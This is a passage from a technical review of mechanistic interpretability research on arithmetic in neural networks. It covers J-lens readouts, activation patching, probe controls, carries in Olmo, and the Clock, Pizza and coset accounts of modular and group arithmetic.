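The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the readable directions. When the researchers prevented this, the effect nearly disappeared. But the original concept was still present in the readable directions during that test and would have competed with the new one. A more cautious conclusion is that the readable part usually has the larger effect when the two parts carry different concepts.

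These results, along with a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, make it more plausible that a number in the readout is used to work out the sum. In the GSM8K test, researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. This lowered Sonnet's score much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. A model that writes down its intermediate results doesn't have to hold as many of them internally. The ablation removed directions for words as well as numbers, so it doesn't show which mattered.

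### Numbers that resist swapping

Other results for numbers were poor. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on countries, number words, months and animals, using four questions for each category. The swaps worked on most country questions but never on number words. Overall, the implied answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

Swaps tended to fail when the lens had barely detected the original concept. Before any intervention, the residual stream aligned less closely with the directions for number words than with those for the other three categories. This fits both earlier explanations, that the model handles small numbers elsewhere or that its directions for them don't match their tokens. Most failed swaps left the original answer ranked first, often with the new answer lower in the ranking, so some may have failed because they were too weak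 rather than because they targeted the wrong thing.

Swapping 21 for 63 may have succeeded because 21 was a result the model had computed. The number words were given in the prompt, as were the 4 and the 17, for which swaps also failed. Perhaps the model writes results into the readable directions so that later steps can use them, and handles given numbers more directly. The sample is too small to tell. Researchers could test this by repeating the failed swaps with directions made from averages, as in the experiment on Opus. If the new swaps worked, the number-token directions would be the cause of the earlier failures. If they also failed, the model would more likely be using the numbers somewhere else.

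### Arithmetic in open models

The *Review* failed to reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen3.6-27B, which it attributes to possible mistakes or a weaker model. The failure came in a general comparison of how well lenses find intermediate results, not in a rerun of the patching experiment on 21, 42 and 49. The comparison required new test questions that Qwen could answer, and little time went into refining them.

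Another possible reason is that Qwen splits numbers into digits, so no J-lens direction stands for 21. At best, "2" and "1" might appear, but these would be hard to tell apart from other uses of the same digits. This would not explain a failure on problems whose intermediate results have only one digit.

Some Llama models avoid this difficulty because they encode numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Meta's small LLaMA 3.2-3B model. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three single-digit numbers, such as 2 + 3 * 3, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly. In 2,799 of these (63.6%), the intermediate result (here 9) was the top-ranked token at some layer between 16 and 27.

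This readout covers many more sums than Claude was given, but it is weaker evidence because nobody replaced the 9 with another number. In the remaining 36.4%, the model answered correctly without its intermediate result ever ranking first. The lens may have failed to detect that result, or the model may have computed the answer another way. It would also help to know how often the lens showed 5, the result of wrongly adding 2 and 3 first. If 5 appeared nearly as often as 9, the model might be completing any small sum in the prompt.

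Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did intervene on the order of operations. For 3 + 4 * 5, the correct answer is 23, and working from left to right gives 35. They swapped some entries between the model's vectors for "+" and "*", and in several cases the top prediction changed to the left-to-right answer. But they chose those entries by how much each one raised the score of that answer. With this kind of search, as with DAS, they may have found a route the model doesn't normally use.

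### Where the numbers meet

A model could add 12 + 30 + 5 by computing 42 at the token "30" and passing it on, or by bringing all three numbers to the last token and adding them there. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested these possibilities on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and gets 99.4% of such sums right.

They removed as much communication between tokens as they could:

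1. For the first 15 layers, no token may learn anything specific about the others. The researchers replace the vector at "30" with its average over many sums that have 30 in the same place and random numbers elsewhere. The average still reflects that 30 is the middle number of a sum, but it contains nothing about the 12.
2. For the next two layers, the last token may read from all the others. The others may not read from one another.
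3. For the remaining 15 layers, the last token works alone.

The stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Extending the first stage by one layer made it fail. So Llama can do all the addition at the last token, without computing 42 at the "30".

A method that is enough to solve the sums may not be the one the model normally uses, so the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens at a single layer in the otherwise intact model. Performance fell sharply when they did this at the layer where the two-layer transfer begins. This shows that the transfer matters, but not whether the last token collects 30 or the partial sum 42, since it would have to read from "30" in either case. The attention heads are more informative, because three important ones attended from the last token to the first, second and third number respectively, and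 did much the same in the unmodified model. If "30" already held the partial sum, attending to the 12 would be largely unnecessary.

When the researchers put simple additions and subtractions into stories about cookies or lines of Python, the same stripped-down model solved at most 2% of the problems, so problems in these forms need more communication between tokens. Mamidanna and colleagues studied only models that store each number as one token, which excludes Qwen.

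It also doesn't show the order of the additions. The last token has 15 layers left after collecting the numbers, so it could add 12 and 30 and then 5, or combine all three at once. Patching the last token in those layers could distinguish these possibilities, using the predictions for three-number sums described earlier. In Claude, the values 21, 42 and 49 all appeared at the last token, which is consistent with a model that gathers the numbers there and then computes in steps.

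*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) argues that Llama 3.1 8B does not build on earlier results when it answers a basic arithmetic question. If the model used the result of one operation in the next, they reason, the numbers for later operations should matter until deeper layers than the numbers for earlier ones. To test this, they replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer changed. All the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and very little after that.

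The findings of Mamidanna and colleagues suggest another explanation. If the model gathers every number at the last token at about the same depth, near its middle layers, then erasing those numbers from their original positions in later layers should make no difference. This would hold whether the model then computes the answer in steps or all at once.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with step-by-step computation. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. The change was much smaller when the skipped layer was in the second half of the model than when it was in the first. If Llama computed 21, 42 and 49 as late as Opus appears to, later layers should depend heavily on what earlier ones in that half had written. The researchers recorded the largest change across tokens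 and problems so that rare cases would count, but they used only ten problems from GSM8K. Few of those may have needed a long chain of unwritten steps, or Llama may do less of this work in its later layers than Opus does.

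## Quantities that can be decoded but are not shown to be used

When researchers replaced the 21 inside Claude's calculation, the answer changed as predicted. In other models, probes have recovered powers, quotients and carries, but changing these quantities did not produce the predicted answers. Either the models do not use these quantities, or the interventions missed the place where they use them.

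### How a probe can find an unused quantity

Like the linear maps used in patching, a linear probe can add up numbers that the model only stores. Suppose a model is adding 38 and 45, and its state contains the units digits, 8 and 5, separately. A probe that gives each digit a weight of 1 adds them to get 13, and it can predict a carry whenever the total is above 9.5, even if the model never adds the digits.

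A probe can predict a carry better than chance even if the activations encode only one of the two digits being added. It can predict a carry when that digit is above 5 and no carry otherwise. With random digits, this is right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for always predicting no carry.

Arithmetic is especially prone to this problem because every intermediate value is a function of the digits in the question. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any function of the input, as long as the model's state still identifies the input.

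### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they devised a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A good probe should therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control, and they call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

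| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on part-of-speech tagging, but the large MLP also learned most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. An equivalent control for a carry probe would assign a random yes or no to each of the 100 pairs of units digits.

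A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

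A high score on a control task, which uses random labels, may come from the model's representations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probing method that looked selective by other tests scored 74.48% on a control task, and it questions the assumption that representations contain nothing that helps predict random labels.

Another control runs the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on a network with random weights that took ELMo's word vectors as input, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

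Training can also leave a network with information that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on ordinary data.

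Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. They then built an artificial task in which a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained one. Smaller networks retained less of this information. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, since a network may store a property for reasons unrelated to its task.

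These controls don't show which of several related quantities a probe is decoding. In 23 × 17, for example, the units digits multiply to 21, which determines both the answer's last digit, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the last digit could succeed by decoding the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested 108 quantities of this kind in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B while the models added or multiplied numbers of up to two digits. They could decode 89% of the quantities, counting each once per model and layer.

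They also fitted curves, such as circles and helices, to the activations for each quantity, then removed the directions that encode related quantities and fitted the curves again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the curve did not increase, and they classed the curve as inherited from a related quantity. Some quantities could hardly have avoided this classification. For example, the average activation for each last digit is a mixture of the averages for the products that end in it, so removing the products' directions also removes the last digit's.

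Inherited curves also affected the output about as often as the others. Removing a curve's directions appreciably changed the correct answer's score in 42% of inherited cases and 41% of the rest. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all of Kumar and colleagues' tests, which covered decodability, shape, ownership and effect on the output. However, the models may well use quantities that failed the ownership test.

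### Extracting a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used two of these controls and then tested whether their model used what the probes had found. They trained small transformers from scratch to give one digit of a number N as written in base B. D is the digit's position, counting from 0 at the right. The answer is:

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 100, B = 3 and D = 2, 3² = 9, 100 ÷ 9 ≈ 11.1 rounds down to 11, and 11 mod 3 = 2. In base 3, 100 is written 10201, and its middle digit is 2.

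Three 10-layer models, trained on N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30, gave the right answer for 99.83% of new combinations of N and B. Each prompt listed N, B and D in that order, then a marker, and the model wrote the answer after it as two decimal digits.

The researchers trained linear probes for every step of the formula and measured R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe predicts. At the token for D, R² was 1.00 for B^D in layer 0, the first layer, and 0.96 for N/B^D in layer 2. R² for the answer reached 0.94 in layer 9, at a position where the model was writing its output. The quantities seemed to appear in the order the formula uses them.

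A regression on the raw values of N, B and D did much worse than the probes, with an R² of 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for N/B^D and 0.33 for the answer, so the probes' accuracy did not come only from a linear relationship with the inputs. The untrained networks were a more serious problem, because probes recovered the intermediate quantities from some of their states nearly as well as after training. Training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1 for N/B^D at the token for D. It closed 98% of the gap for B^D in layer 0 and 89% for the answer in layer 9.

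The perfect score for B^D also does not establish that the model computes this power. The probing data contained at most ten bases, and the researchers divided it at random into training and test sets, so the same pairs of B and D would have appeared in both. A probe that identified the pair from the activations could output the power it had learned for that pair in training, even if the model had not computed it. A control task that assigned each pair a random number would show how well a probe can score by memorising pairs.

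To find out what the model used, Darade and Thorat first stopped the output positions from attending to the token for D. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 still left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%. The output positions therefore got most of what they needed from this token before layer 4. N/B^D was already decodable by then, so the timing alone does not show what information they received.

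Patching gave a clearer answer. Attention reads from a position through two vectors computed from its residual stream, a key and a value. The researchers replaced the keys and values at the token for D with those from a donor prompt, at every layer, but only for the output positions. The rest of the run used the original prompt. Each donor differed from the original in N, B or D alone and had a different answer. With the original prompt N = 100, B = 3, D = 2, whose answer is 2, the donors could be:

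| Donor prompt | Donor's answer | Measured result of such patches |
|---|---|---|
| N = 200, B = 3, D = 2 | 1 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 100, B = 5, D = 2 | 4 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 100, B = 3, D = 1 | 0 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

If the output positions had received N/B^D by this route, the first donor would have supplied 200 ÷ 9 ≈ 22.2 in place of 11.1, and the answer would have changed from 2 to 1. If they had received B^D, the second donor would have supplied 25 in place of 9, which would also have changed the answer. The answer did not change with either donor, so the output positions got the value of D from this token and nothing that depended on N or B, although a probe could decode both N/B^D and B^D there.

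The model might still have combined N, B and D somewhere else before the output. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention connections that was enough to do the task. The circuits they found kept about 20% of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and answered 93.40% of new problems correctly. In these circuits, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. Ignoring layers, 18 connections appeared in at least one of the three models' circuits, and 17 of them appeared in all three. Because the circuits failed on some problems, the models may also use other routes, and the researchers do not claim that the circuit is the only one.

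They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs. The model may compute B^D and N/B^D there. If so, it would be using the formula, but not the copies that the probes found at the token for D. Darade and Thorat suggest that unused copies might exist because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so processing that is useful at the output positions may also run where nothing uses the result. To settle whether the model uses the formula, researchers would have to patch candidate values of N/B^D in the residual streams at the output positions.

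### Carries in Olmo 3

Carries are a natural next test because people use them when adding on paper. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) traced multi-digit addition through Llama-3-8B-Instruct using only probes and the logit lens. Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* added interventions, on an early fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and on the final version, whose further training included reinforcement learning.

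Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71.1% in the early version and 73.8% in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written working, their accuracy fell to 57.2% and 60.8%, so they could decode almost nothing about the carry there.

Even the higher figures are modest. If the digits were random, a probe that decoded just one digit from the previous column could predict the carry about 75% of the time. This comparison is only approximate because Dalton balanced the problems by their number of carries, but the probes may have decoded only partial information about the operands.

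Dalton then tried three interventions, each meant to change the carry into one column without affecting any other digit of the answer. For instance, if a column contains 4 and 3, removing an incoming carry should change that column's digit in the answer from 8 to 7.

The first intervention moved the activation along the probe's direction to the average position for the opposite carry, at one token and one layer at a time. On 73 problems, Dalton compared its effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. The carry direction shifted the log-odds of the predicted answer against the original one by 0.004 more than the random directions in the early version, and by 0.002 less in the final one. Both differences are indistinguishable from zero.

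For the second, Dalton used Boundless DAS to search for a subspace that behaved like the carry. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping this subspace produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. The results were similarly low on the pairs used to choose the best settings (3.1% and 9.4%), so poor generalisation does not explain them. The subspaces also used about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, which is a lot for a quantity that is either 0 or 1.

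The third intervention replaced entire activations. Dalton tried every layer boundary and spans of one, two or eight tokens on a few problems, then chose the activations at layer 27 of 32 for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. Replacing these never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs. On 15 pairs taken from the models' own working, the same kind of replacement made the predicted digit slightly more likely, raising its odds relative to the original digit by roughly 20% to 50%.

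The study's results for written reasoning were more positive. All three versions tested were more accurate when given the final version's working than when given the earlier versions' working. Blocking attention to both the statement that produces a carry and the one that applies it also changed the final version's answers more often than blocking attention to random pairs of statements.

### What a failed intervention shows

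Darade and Thorat also found that their patch had no effect when the donor differed in N or B. But the same patch changed the answer almost every time when the donor differed in D, so it reached the output positions and could affect what they did. This makes its failure for N and B informative. Dalton had no comparable success with carries, so those interventions may have failed either because the model does not use a carry or because they would have missed any carry it did use.

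One reason to suspect a miss is that the text still stated the carry. In the DAS experiment, the model had to continue a written calculation that stated the carry at the end of each completed column. Just before the point Dalton chose for the swap, the text repeated the carry in the next column. Swapping part of one activation did not change these words, so later layers and tokens could read the carry from them again.

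A probe's direction can also be a poor guide to the one that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens in linear regression. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions, and the weight that the probe gives to each is:

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is 0 in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. With 100 examples, the second covariance could easily be due to chance. Ordinary regression gives the first direction a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10, so steering along the probe would mostly move the activations in the second direction, along which they hardly vary, and this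 may have no effect. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people born in different decades of the twentieth century. They replaced the component of one person's activation along a probe's direction with another person's, then measured how far the model's predicted birth decade was from the second person's. The average squared error was 13.7 for a probe fit by ordinary regression, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 for a probe whose penalty they chose for its effect on the output, and 6.4 for DAS. If they had tried only the first probe, they might have concluded that the model did not use a linear representation of birth year.

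In a second, much smaller transformer, the ordinary probe decoded new examples better than the penalised one, but steering with it still had almost no effect. Testing a probe on new data therefore does not always reveal that steering with it will fail.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for a probe that predicts whether statements are true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%. Removing random features changed 1%.

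Dalton's carry probes used a fixed penalty that was not chosen for its effect on the output. They also had at most 192 training examples for 4,096 dimensions. Many directions can separate so few examples, and the one the probe learned may have had little to do with how the model adds. This makes the steering result the weakest of the three.

Dalton also suggests that the model may encode the carry non-linearly. This could explain why steering and DAS failed, since both use linear directions. It explains the activation patching result less well, because copying an entire activation copies everything at that position, however the model encodes it. That result more likely means that the carry was spread over more tokens than the patch covered, or that the model read it again from an earlier part of the text. The eight-token patch at layer 27 may also have come too late to affect the calculation.

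Finally, the model may have no variable that corresponds to the carry, just as a program that looks sums up in a table has none. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cautions that the concepts a language model uses may not match those people use for the same task. Dalton reports a similar problem with carries in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where patching the circuits found for individual digits did not adjust the carry correctly.

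There is stronger evidence for a carry in other models. In MIB's addition task, researchers swap the carry between two-digit sums. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so putting the second sum's carry into the first should give 32. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that DAS achieved an IIA of 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 45% for swapping the whole activation. In Gemma-2 2B, both reached only 35%. The Llama result is moderate evidence for something like a carry, though a linear map could also have computed it from the stored digits. It also shows that a failure in Olmo should not be generalized to all language models.

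A simple additional test on Olmo would be to change "carry 1" to "carry 0" wherever it appears in the written calculation before the column being tested. If the next digit changed as predicted, the model would be using the written carry, and the earlier interventions would have failed because they left the written carry in place. If the digit stayed the same, the model would probably be recomputing the carry from the original numbers.

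## Several algorithms for one answer in small trained networks

Language models such as Olmo are too large for researchers to check every route by which a carry might reach the answer. In small networks trained on a single task, researchers can run every possible input and examine every neuron, but they have still disagreed about which algorithm produces the correct answers.

### Adding on a circle

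The best-studied task is modular addition, where the network must give the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out a procedure that a small transformer seemed to use. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this procedure the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza.

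Both start by placing each number on a circle:

number a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k sets the angle w between neighbouring numbers. With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, the point (0, 1).

The Clock adds the two angles, using the standard trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

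sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 10 and 3 these give 0.87 and 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network then scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to this one:

Clock score of c = cos w(a + b − c)

The correct answer scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and all other answers score lower. This procedure has to multiply one input by the other. A transformer can do this with attention because the attention weights depend on the inputs.

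The Pizza avoids that multiplication by averaging the two points. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. In general:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint for 0 + 1 is also at 15 degrees but near the rim, and the midpoint for 5 + 8 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

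To get the answer, the network has to double the angle and treat opposite slices alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In the simplest version, a midpoint (x, y) becomes:

(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2)

For 10 and 3 the result is (0.18, 0.09). This is at about 27 degrees, so 1 is still the nearest answer. The scores are approximately:

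Pizza score of c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is a weakness. The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 3 and 9, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers are 2 and 0. Networks can get around this by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

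### Measurements that separate the Clock from the Pizza

A probe would find circles in a network using either procedure. To tell the two apart, Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, so attention could not multiply the inputs. Both networks learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
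|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the six main dimensions of the number vectors | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in the vector for a with how it responds to the same change in the vector for b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the two responses should be the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses generally differ.

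Distance irrelevance is the typical variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, whose score for the correct answer depends on a − b, and higher for the Clock.

When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

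Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between the two extremes. As attention became more flexible, the measurements changed sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like. In wider networks, this change happened only with more flexible attention. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task had clearly circular number vectors. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

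### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

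In their account, a neuron narrows down the answer more loosely, by responding when the answer lies within some stretch of one circle. Several circles together leave a single candidate, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. In networks made only of MLP layers, the researchers could replace every neuron's input with fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy on new sums. In later layers of transformers, the fit also needed terms that depend directly on a + b.

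Under this account, Clock and Pizza circuits can differ in detail, just as two programs can implement the same search method with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They examined the inputs that neurons receive from one circle in the two networks Zhong and colleagues had trained. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should form a ring. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as averaged points would, and two dimensions explained over 99% of their variation.

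The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. The same pattern appeared across hundreds of newly trained networks. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, where neurons responded most strongly differed by 0.02 between networks with standard attention and those with fixed attention. Both differed by about 0.1 from networks that simply add the two vectors.

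The disc is strong evidence against the Clock as originally described, because the Clock finishes adding the angles before the MLP. But the two groups measured different things. Gradient symmetry depends on the whole path from inputs to scores, and networks that all have a disc at one stage can still differ at others.

Researchers could test the difference more directly by reflecting the neurons' input through the centre of every circle at once. In a Pizza network, each reflected point would stay on the same line, so the answer should not change. In a Clock network, every angle would shift by 180 degrees, and the correct answer should drop from the highest score to the lowest.

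Two more papers give reasons to separate features from algorithms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies that a network learns to its random starting weights, so two networks can use the same method with different frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) argues that finding periodic features in a network is not enough to show that it runs an algorithm for addition. Such an algorithm also has to multiply a factor that depends on *a* by a factor that depends on *b*, and the paper finds these products in the MLP of an image-generating model.

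Networks can also look more different than they are. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, whereas those trained on addition used only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which the researchers listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Listing the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition on a circle of six positions.

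A language model may use another algorithm for the same kind of question. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by first adding in base 10 and then converting the sum to a position in the cycle.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group, because making one rearrangement after another gives a third. Two research teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to output the third rearrangement given the first two, but they reached different conclusions about how the network computes it.

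Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed a generalisation of the Clock that represents each rearrangement x as a matrix ρ(x). Multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarise the proposed steps:

1. Convert the inputs x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
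2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy), where xy means y followed by x.
3. Score each candidate answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z.

If z is correct, xyz⁻¹ leaves every card where it was, and the trace is as large as possible.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that the network multiplies such matrices, apart from a simple case that records whether a rearrangement is even or odd. In their account, most neurons instead check where a single card ends up. These neurons distinguish sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move card 1 to place 5.

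Suppose a neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in place 5. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. Its input is the value of the place from which x moves a card to place 5, minus the value of the place to which y moves card 1. If y moves card 1 to place 2 and x moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the input is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If x instead moves the card in place 1 to place 5, the input is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts card 1 in place 5. The neuron also does not fire when the input is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Similar checks for all 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify the answer.

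The two accounts can predict the same scores. For one set of matrices that these networks often learn, the trace is one less than the number of cards that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place. That number equals the number of cards that xy and z put in the same place. A network that only checked where cards go could therefore produce scores that look like the result of matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. They also made changes whose effects their account predicts. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the neurons' usual function with an absolute value, so that negative totals counted too, reduced the networks' average error, which was already tiny.

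Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used a stricter test, which asks whether an explanation is complete enough to prove how accurate a network is:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Prove how far the correct answer's score exceeds every other score in that network.
3. Calculate the largest possible difference between its scores and those of the real network.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

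Simply running all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements would give the exact accuracy, so the proof is only useful if the explanation makes it faster.

Neither earlier account gave a useful bound. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy on all 100 networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained, since it leaves too many of the weights unspecified. The matrix account does not explain how the neurons would do the multiplication. The researchers therefore proposed a circuit that combines parts of both:

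score of z = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. In the main case, b and b′ each run over five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card or place, and the vector a gives each of them a value, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. The ReLU term is the coset check. The term before it uses the matrices to set how much each check lowers each candidate's score.

This explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. Calculating the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Many of the networks with poor guarantees visibly departed from the proposed circuit, for example because the value of a varied between neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore say they understand only about half of the networks.

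The circuit also explains an earlier puzzle about why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another that seems equally complex. The first needs only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

An explanation can be true even if its guarantee is 0%, because turning an informal account into a proof requires choices, and some of those made for the coset account may have been too pessimistic. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it. Passing those interventions is therefore weak evidence that a network uses cosets in the way proposed.

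### Several mechanisms in one network

The networks discussed so far could learn a fixed vector for each number or rearrangement. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "kb = i", whose letters stand for elements of small groups. The assignment of letters to elements changed with every sequence, so the network could not rely on fixed vectors and had to work out the answer to "xy =" from the earlier facts.

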